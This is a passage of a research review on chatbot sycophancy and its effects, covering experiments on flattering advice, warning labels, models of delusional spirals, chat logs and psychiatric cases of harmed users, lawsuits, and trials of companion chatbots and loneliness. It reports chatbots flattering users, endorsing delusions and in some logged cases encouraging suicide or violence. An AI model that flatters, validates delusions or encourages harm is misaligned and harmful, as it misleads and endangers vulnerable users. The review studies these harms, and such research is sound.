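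The same team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, which partly addresses the complaint that eight rounds of chat are too few. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly situations in which they had done or were considering something unwise. Those with the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though satisfaction was an exploratory measure. They spent as much time with other people, and they did not become less humble about their opinions or more inclined to rate themselves above average. The trial is evidence that weeks of flattery have a modest effect on how people feel about their friends and relatives, but not that they severely impair people's judgment.

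None of these studies followed people to find out whether they apologised or whether the other person forgave them, and stated intentions are an uncertain guide to either.

### Are online judges too harsh?

Commenters on "Am I the Asshole" are strangers who risk little by being blunt, and other users vote for the comments they enjoy. If these commenters are harsher than most people, a chatbot that is only ordinarily polite could look flattering by comparison.

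Meng, a biologist at Peking University, raised a version of this objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but argues, in a passage quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), that online comments and expert answers may not represent real social life, where people flatter each other too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and harder to use, which could put people off, and that the problem of balancing support with disagreement is still unsolved, particularly for vulnerable people.

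In their published response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single group of humans is the right standard, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be impartial. They report similar results with paid online workers as judges instead of Reddit users. They say it is an open question whether the judgments of friends and relatives would be closer to those of the chatbots or further away.

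This dispute affects the 49% figure far more than it affects the experiments. If the forum's users are too severe, the models may be less biased than they appear, but the flattering replies still made people less willing to apologise than the critical ones did. What the user wanted also matters. A man who complains to his brother about his wife knows that his brother is on his side and can allow for that, but he has no reason to do so with a chatbot he thinks is impartial.

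### Does it help to know that a chatbot flatters?

If people could discount flattery once they knew about it, a warning would be a simple remedy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people talk about a real conflict in their lives with the flattering chatbot from Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. One group saw no label. Others saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this could harm their relationships and wellbeing.

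Identifying the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less and want to return to it slightly less, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings felt about as much in the right, and were about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no label. The data are consistent with a small benefit, but not with one large enough to undo the effect of the flattery.

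The warnings therefore lowered acceptance but did not reliably reduce the influence on conduct, which suggests that becoming more suspicious may not protect users. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people rated a reply lower if they thought it came from an AI but were equally swayed by it.

### Confidence and political attitudes

Flattery can also make people more confident in beliefs unrelated to a quarrel. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly well.

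Suppose a person sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. She thinks it is equally likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" or just "even numbers". To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that 10 possible sequences fit the first rule and 100 fit the second, including those 10. She tells a chatbot her first guess, and it offers 8-10-12. A random sequence has a 1 in 10 chance of being 8-10-12 under the first rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the second, so she updates her belief like this:

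new odds = old odds × (1/10) / (1/100) = 1 × 10 = 10 to 1

She is now 91% sure of the first rule, and another such example would make her 99% sure. Her reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked its examples at random from those that fit the true rule. But it picked them to fit her guess, so they are no evidence for it. Something similar may happen when a man asks a chatbot why his sister is avoiding him, adds that she is probably jealous, and gets a list of signs of jealousy.

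Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a puzzle of this kind, in which the true rule was that all three numbers were even. The rule was found by 29.5% of those who got random examples, compared with 5.9% of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1, whose confidence also rose about as much as that of people using a chatbot instructed to flatter. When the chatbot chose examples that contradicted people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which was not reliably more than the 8.4% who found it when the chatbot chose examples that confirmed their guesses.

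*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable ones did the reverse. The flattering chatbots also made people more likely to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

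Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the first experiment, on gun control, tested GPT-4o without special instructions and included a control group that talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret the results as showing that such standard models did not affect political attitudes, and that models the researchers told to flatter or disagree did so only sometimes. They also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which a chatbot's agreement raised people's trust in it but left their attitudes to self-driving cars largely unchanged.

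Rathje and colleagues' third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme, while validation was mainly responsible for people's enjoyment. This is encouraging for designers because it suggests a chatbot could give both sides of a question and still be pleasant to talk to.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that flattering advice always entrenches people. They had 1,500 participants make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, dividing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then made their decision either after chatting with an AI or without a chat. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had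 leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would drive participants apart. The chatbot with extra flattery also brought people closer together, but by less.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, allow for it, and learn from the information that remains. This is less convincing for personal conflicts, because the warning labels failed. A more likely reason for the difference is that a chatbot has information about investments that the user lacks, but in a quarrel it has only the user's side of the story. It can still prompt the user to consider what the other person would say, but the flattering version seldom did.

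### Are lonely, anxious or hostile people affected more?

The participants in these experiments were mostly ordinary American adults recruited online. In Cheng and colleagues' studies, their average age was 38. The researchers reasonably kept the conflicts fairly minor to avoid distressing anyone. The experiments therefore leave out the people and quarrels that cause most concern.

Some studies tested whether certain people were more susceptible to flattery. Cheng and colleagues looked at demographics, attitudes to AI and a ten-item personality questionnaire, and found that flattery affected people of all kinds. People who felt positive about AI became somewhat more convinced that they were right in the first experiment, but personality made no notable difference. In Ibrahim and colleagues' research on close relationships, the main effects were no stronger among people with weaker social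 ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Weak social ties are the closest measure of loneliness in these studies, and low agreeableness is a rough stand-in for hostility. No experiment recruited people because they were severely lonely, anxious or aggressive.

The tests were also too weak to rule out a difference. In the live experiment, the effect on willingness to repair was −0.49, with a margin of error of about 0.27. If one participant in ten was seriously lonely, the margin for that group would be about 0.85, so the tests could easily have missed an effect twice as large as everyone else's.

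In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users named isolated people and those with mental health problems as most likely to become dependent on ChatGPT's praise. This is only their opinion, but Conlon and Schwardmann offer a more concrete hint. They found that AI advice did less to bring opposing views together among people who used AI less than once a week. Those people may be less practised at discounting flattery, which could matter for older people who are new to chatbots.

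The same effect could also do more harm to vulnerable people. Someone with a dozen friends still has company if one quarrel is never repaired. Nina's cleaners have quit and her daughter dreads visiting. If a chatbot agreed with Nina that her daughter was being oversensitive, she might lose her only remaining regular visitor.

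## Chatbots that agree with delusions, violent plans and suicidal thoughts

A chatbot that flatters a user about a quarrel may lead her to lose a friend. The same agreeableness can do far more damage if she thinks that her family is spying on her or that she would be better off dead. The danger may grow in a feedback loop. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot treats it as plausible. She takes the reply as independent support, becomes surer, and returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot also accepts.

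*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) named this loop after a condition in which two people come to share a delusion. A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite any evidence against it. Delusions are common in psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. News reports often call the chatbot cases "AI psychosis", but this is not a recognised diagnosis.

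### A model of delusional spirals

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned the loop into a mathematical model. Its user is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which means that she changes her mind exactly as much as probability theory says the evidence warrants. She wonders whether vaccines are safe, which is true in the model, or dangerous. At first she thinks the two equally likely. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

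1. The user voices one of the two views. The surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the false belief.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. A share π of its replies are sycophantic, which means that it picks or invents whatever best supports the view she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
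4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot chose at random and told the truth.

If vaccines really were dangerous, 60% of facts would favour that view instead of 40%. A reply suggesting danger therefore changes her odds like this:

new odds of danger = old odds × 0.6 / 0.4 = old odds × 1.5

One such reply moves her odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, so she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous. A second moves them to 2.25:1, or 69%. A reply in favour of safety cancels one of these steps. She becomes more than 99% sure once she has heard 12 more replies for the false belief than against it. Chandra and colleagues count this level of certainty as a catastrophic spiral.

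An impartial chatbot will rarely take her that far, because only 40% of its replies favour the false belief. A sycophantic chatbot's replies depend on what she says. If half of them are sycophantic, the chance becomes:

chance that the next reply supports the false belief = 0.5 × her belief in it + 0.5 × 0.4

When she is 50% sure of her mistaken belief, the chatbot has a 45% chance of confirming it, so she still tends to drift towards the truth. That chance rises to about 55% when she is 69% sure and to 65% when she is 90% sure. Two misleading replies at the start are enough to make the chatbot more likely to confirm her mistake than to correct it.

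Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with the impartial chatbot, but half the simulated users became convinced of the falsehood when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Even 10% sycophancy caused significantly more spirals than none. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's view, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level, so the feedback loop between user and chatbot adds to the harm that false information does by itself.

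Chandra and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true facts. This reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which of two facts to report. The chance that at least one of them favours the false belief is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. The second remedy was to warn the user, who then tried to work out how sycophantic the chatbot was. This helped a lot, but spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that the user discounted it. When the two remedies were combined, spirals still increased with sycophancy. Selected facts misled the warned user more than invented ones did, probably because the selection was harder to spot. Warning labels also failed when Ibrahim and colleagues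 tested them on real people, though those people were discussing quarrels.

### What the model assumes

In the model, the chatbot is the user's only source of information. Real users may also hear from people who would not adjust the facts to what the user had just said, such as a sister who might laugh at the idea or a pharmacist who might explain the side effects. The model therefore fits an isolated person better than someone who talks to others every day. This is a reason to expect isolated people to be at greater risk, but the model cannot test that because it has no variable for isolation or illness.

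Chandra and colleagues also note that spirals become rarer if the user starts out more confident of the truth, and few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they have discovered faster-than-light travel. The simulated user also keeps talking for 100 rounds, while many people would lose interest before then.

The user, like the perfect reasoner in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, goes wrong without being ill or foolish. But she never becomes deluded in the psychiatric sense, because twelve replies in the other direction would bring her confidence back to about 50%, while a person with a delusion may dismiss any amount of evidence. The model also doesn't explain why some people stop sleeping or hear voices. It describes how a belief could take hold, and researchers need to study real conversations to find out whether this happens.

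### Chat logs from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people whose use of chatbots had ended badly. The researchers found these people through a survey, word of mouth, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study can describe such conversations but can't estimate how common they are. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

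The team had a language model label every message according to 28 descriptions, such as "endorses a delusion". In a check of 560 messages, its labels agreed with the majority of human judges 77.9% of the time. About half of the logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, and about half included discussion of whether the chatbot was conscious. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by describing an idea as worth billions. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to fall in love.

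Two researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The table shows how often chatbots responded in each way. Some responses fall into more than one row.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act (for suicide, this includes pointing to help) | 56.4% | 16.7% |
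| Encouraged the act or made it easier | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The chatbots responded much better to suicidal thoughts than to violent ones, perhaps because developers have put more work into responses about suicide. One man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then take revenge if he still wanted to. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

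Moore and colleagues report in their introduction and chart that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases, but the text of their results gives 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since it nearly matches the 16.7% of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence. Neither figure can establish a general rate, because the sample was 82 messages from a few people. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, still describes the evidence on violence as limited.

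### Do users lead chatbots, or chatbots users?

A chatbot that agrees with a delusion may make it worse, or may only repeat what the user would have believed anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from the same 19 people. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

The researchers estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of further ones, and how fast this effect faded. They measured effects in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. They measured fading by half-life, the number of turns the influenced party takes before the effect falls by half. The average effect depends on the size of each message's effect, its half-life, and how often delusional messages occurred.

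| Influence of earlier messages | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's on the chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot's on the user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's on the user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's on the chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but became the stronger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was the largest on average. A delusional message from the chatbot roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional too, so a chatbot that had called someone a prophet tended to keep doing so.

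The researchers' model fitted the logs significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence that the chatbots' messages helped predict users' later messages, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots influenced them. If a man is becoming manic, his messages may grow stranger by the hour, and the chatbot's replies may be an early sign of where he was heading anyway. The labelling could also have created part of the link. The language model that labelled each message also saw the three before it, so it may have read a vague "yes, exactly" as delusional because the chatbot had just said something delusional.

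If the main cause is the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies, training on approval can be only part of the explanation. Language models continue the text they are given, so a long conversation about a secret mission makes them more likely to write more of it. A developer could remove every reward for flattery and still have a chatbot that fails to recover from its own mistakes. Mehta and colleagues therefore want safety tests to check whether a chatbot can correct itself after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

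### Cases in psychiatric records

Health records include patients who never joined a support group. *Aarhus University's New research* describes a search for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. Chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening their delusions. The search also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

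The Danish team, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, thinks it saw only a small part of the problem, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. It also says the study does not prove causation. According to Fortune (2026), Østergaard warns that chatbots are designed to target the most vulnerable. Health records cannot show what designers intended, and a chatbot that agrees with everybody would harm vulnerable people most even if nobody designed it to target them.

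In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre. They found 28 patients (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. The researchers judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. In six others, the chatbot had become the subject of the delusion. Most of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

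For 17 of the 28, this was their first episode of psychosis, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who used chatbots harmlessly. This may be because people are especially open to persuasion while a delusion is forming, or because clinicians ask new patients more about what they were doing before they fell ill. Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but more than half of the study period also came after that date and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout, which weakens this evidence.

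*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him or recover his mind, but it also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and that she was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.

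The chatbot clearly encouraged her, but she was also taking a prescribed stimulant, had a history of depression and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later she fell ill again after coming off her antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulant and losing more sleep. By then the chatbot was GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate. Her delusions developed largely without its encouragement this time, which weakens the case for blaming the chatbot for the first episode.

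*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot seemed to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The title attributes his psychosis to substance use, but even if drugs made him ill, a chatbot that talks a patient out of treatment could do serious harm.

Totals of published cases can be misleading. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 synthesis, includes an expert's letter and a literature review among its numbered cases, so its case total is not a count of patients.

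### Chail, Soelberg and Raine

The best-known cases have reached the courts, so allegations need to be distinguished from findings. Jaswant Singh Chail's case ended in a criminal conviction. On Christmas Day 2021, aged 19, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika character called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a psychiatric hospital, after finding that he had been psychotic. Chail had earlier applied for military and police jobs to get close to the royal family, which suggests the chatbot encouraged a plan he already had.

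In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in Connecticut. According to Futurism, ChatGPT allegedly helped convince him that she was part of a conspiracy to spy on him. His mother's estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that December. Because Soelberg is dead, there can be no criminal trial to examine his state of mind, and ChatGPT's role is a matter for the civil courts.

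Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next. Moore and colleagues list seven further suits that campaigners filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations including delusions, dependence and suicide. Complaints give only one side's account, and lawyers choose which messages to quote.

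### How many users are affected?

The only estimates for ChatGPT as a whole come from its maker, OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users whose messages showed possible signs of three problems. The table applies these shares to the more than 800 million weekly users reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and to the 900 million reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column assumes the shares did not change.

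| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Futurism's figure of 2.4 million people confiding suicidal thoughts equals the sum of the last two rows for October.

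OpenAI warns that its estimates may change considerably, because the signs are rare and its detection system raises some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania. The system could also miss people who hide their symptoms or describe them indirectly.

These figures also count people who seem unwell whether or not ChatGPT made them so. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300 worldwide, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic. OpenAI's figure is the share of users with possible symptoms from any cause, while Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% is the share of patients whose records link worsening psychosis to a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues say that the two figures converge, but both could be right even if they differed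 widely.

### Do chatbots cause these crises?

*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026), a news report from October 2026, said in its headline that chatbots appeared to be causing serious psychological harms, according to new research. That research was *Tool or Companion?*, a review by Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) with no new data. They write that the risk is that AI acts as "an amplifier of existing vulnerabilities", not that it directly causes mental illness. Their main evidence from real delusional conversations is the study by Mehta and colleagues, so the review should not count as separate support for that study.

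Illness can lead to heavy chatbot use as well as result from it. Someone in the early stages of psychosis or mania may sleep little, avoid friends and want to discuss a grand theory at four in the morning, when only a chatbot is available. The hours of conversation would then be a symptom, but a doctor reading the logs later could easily mistake them for the cause.

Coincidence must also explain some cases. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used chatbots for their mental health, though some of those surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. If even a quarter of people use chatbots this way, about a quarter of those who fall ill will have done so recently, even if chatbots have no effect. Earlier patients included radio and television in their delusions, and few people would say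 that television caused them.

Unlike a television, however, a chatbot replies, and it can add new details to a delusion. Pierre and colleagues concluded from their patient's logs that the chatbot had played an active part in forming her beliefs. The logs from the 19 users fit that view, and Chandra and colleagues have modelled how this could happen. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, finds that the reported cases cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. The review is right that the cases are not proof, but amplification is the most plausible reading of them as a whole, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic.

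Mehta and colleagues say that an experiment to settle the matter would be unethical, because researchers would have to encourage people's delusions. A company with a safer model ready could avoid this problem by releasing the model to a random half of its users a few weeks early, then comparing how many in each half later showed signs of delusions or suicidal intent. Nobody would get a worse chatbot than the one already in use.

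### Chatbots that calm people or direct them to help

The same systems sometimes help. In the conversations Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in more than half of the cases involving suicidal thoughts, even though the researchers had selected conversations that went wrong. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite a study in which some Replika users said the app had eased their suicidal thoughts. They also cite a national randomised trial in which a chatbot that experts had adapted for the purpose reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. The trial is stronger evidence than the Replika users' own accounts, but a chatbot built for treatment may behave very differently from a general assistant.

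General assistants appear to be improving. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update to GPT-5, then had clinicians compare its replies with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations. The updated model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer in those about suicide. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Bergson and colleagues cite independent simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

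Mehta and colleagues note that flatly denying a delusion often fails, so a good reply does more than contradict the user. In OpenAI's example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The chatbot tells him that it takes his fear seriously, says clearly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests that he talk to a doctor or someone he trusts. OpenAI did not report what users did next, so it is unknown whether such replies lead people to seek help.

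## Companion chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Most people who confide in a chatbot are neither deluded nor suicidal. The main worry for them is dependence, which could develop slowly even if the chatbot never gave bad advice.

Using AI for company is already common. In a survey of 2,028 British adults by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily, mostly with general assistants such as ChatGPT. Attachment is rarer. In a British and American survey reported in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots as company. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and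 no other age group had a higher rate.

### How a chatbot builds attachment

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, built a companion chatbot called Jessie for their experiments. After every ten messages from the user, a language model summarised what the conversation had revealed about them, and Jessie used the summary in later conversations. A chatbot with this kind of memory can ask how yesterday's job interview went. After several pilots, the researchers settled on instructions for Jessie to be caring and friendly without being too enthusiastic.

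Constant availability also matters. Unlike a friend, a chatbot can reply at any hour, has no troubles of its own and needs no favours in return. Jessie even messaged users to check on them after two minutes of silence.

Some users also feel that their chatbot needs them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, cite research in which people saw their Replika as a partner with emotional needs and felt obligations towards it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) treats companions as something people both rely on and look after. Looking after a chatbot may be a large part of the appeal for someone whom nobody else seems to need. It also makes leaving harder, because the user may feel she is abandoning someone.

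Dependence could develop through habit. A student who has moved to a new city might talk to a chatbot every evening because it is easier than ringing people she hardly knows. If she feels better and so rings them less, they may stop inviting her, leaving her more evenings with only the chatbot to talk to. With each conversation she misses a little social practice, much as Marie missed a walk to the kitchen each time the robot fetched her a drink. But talking to the chatbot could also make the student confident enough to ring people. Axios lists practice for human conversation among the reasons people give for using chatbots.

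To find out which happens, researchers have to separate liking, wanting and benefiting, which usually go together. Kirk and colleagues take the first two from research on addiction. Liking is the pleasure of an experience, and wanting is the urge to seek it out or continue it. A smoker may want cigarettes that he no longer much likes. Benefiting means being better off for the experience in health, mood or relationships. Ratings mostly measure liking and usage logs mostly measure wanting, but neither measures benefit.

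### Relief after a single conversation

Talking to a companion chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a while. In one experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with a stranger, using YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after the AI and by 7.1 points after the stranger. YouTube made no reliable difference, and doing nothing made people 4.9 points lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the AI and 46 to a stranger. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits, mainly for misunderstanding a question about the procedure, but the results held when those people were included.

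In another experiment, the researchers spent a week comparing 314 people who talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day with 362 who only reported how lonely they were. Among those who talked to Jessie, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. Loneliness fell after the conversations every day, with the largest drop on the first day. After their conversations, these people were also about 5 points less lonely than the comparison group.

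Jessie seems to have provided repeated relief but no lasting improvement. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and at least as fast among the people who had no chatbot. However, a week is a short time in which to see lasting improvement.

De Freitas and colleagues tested what relieved loneliness by giving 1,381 people one of three chatbots based on the same language model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with a formal assistant that offered no emotional replies. It did not reliably change with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and units. Participants' ratings of how heard they felt averaged 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively, and explained more of the relief than their ratings of the chatbot's competence did. Removing a chatbot's warmth to prevent attachment would therefore also remove much of the comfort.

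There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, participants answered the same questions about loneliness just before and after a chat, which may have led them to guess what the researchers expected, although a further experiment with questions only after the chat also found a benefit. Second, most participants were ordinary online workers who were not very lonely to begin with.

How much a chatbot appears to reduce loneliness also depends on what it is compared with. Talking to a chatbot is better than talking to no one, but a student might otherwise talk to a classmate. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The peers had met briefly in person beforehand, which may explain part of the difference.

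### Trials that lasted a month

If relief from loneliness accumulated with chatbot use, people should be less lonely after a month of it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run by a team that included researchers from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or free conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

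The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. A March 2025 version of the paper did report some differences. For example, voice seemed at first to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. These differences deserve little weight because they did not appear in both analyses.

Fang and colleagues found a more consistent pattern when they compared people by how much they chose to use the chatbot. Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent than lighter users, and spent less time with other people. But the trial didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. Someone going through a breakup, for example, would probably have used the chatbot more and felt lonelier anyway. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also can't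 show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

Experiments have produced different results on whether talking to chatbots makes people lonelier. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant effect on people's social health, loneliness or relationships. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a much larger experiment from the research network CESifo that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. Its results suggest that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier, even if they feel better about the conversation itself. The two results may be compatible, because an experiment of that size can detect effects that smaller trials would miss, including effects too small for any one person to notice.

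### Wanting a chatbot without benefiting from it

Kirk and colleagues ran the trial that best separates liking, wanting and benefiting. They took one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and varied how much relationship-seeking behaviour it showed towards users. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this behaviour, called a steering vector, and added more or less of it while the model was writing. Their five versions, which included the unaltered model, ranged from one with cold, formal replies to one whose replies included jokes, claims of feelings and experiences, and interest in the user.

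They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults one version to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All outcomes are on 100-point scales except the last two, which are in standard deviations.

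| Outcome | What it measures | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Liking | +7.4 |
| Likeable | Liking | +5.4 |
| Helpful | Usefulness | +0.2 (not reliable) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Attachment | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | Attachment | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI between conversations | Attachment | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | Wanting | +5.8 |
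| Mood just after a conversation | Brief benefit | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after the month | Lasting benefit | 0.00 (not reliable) |
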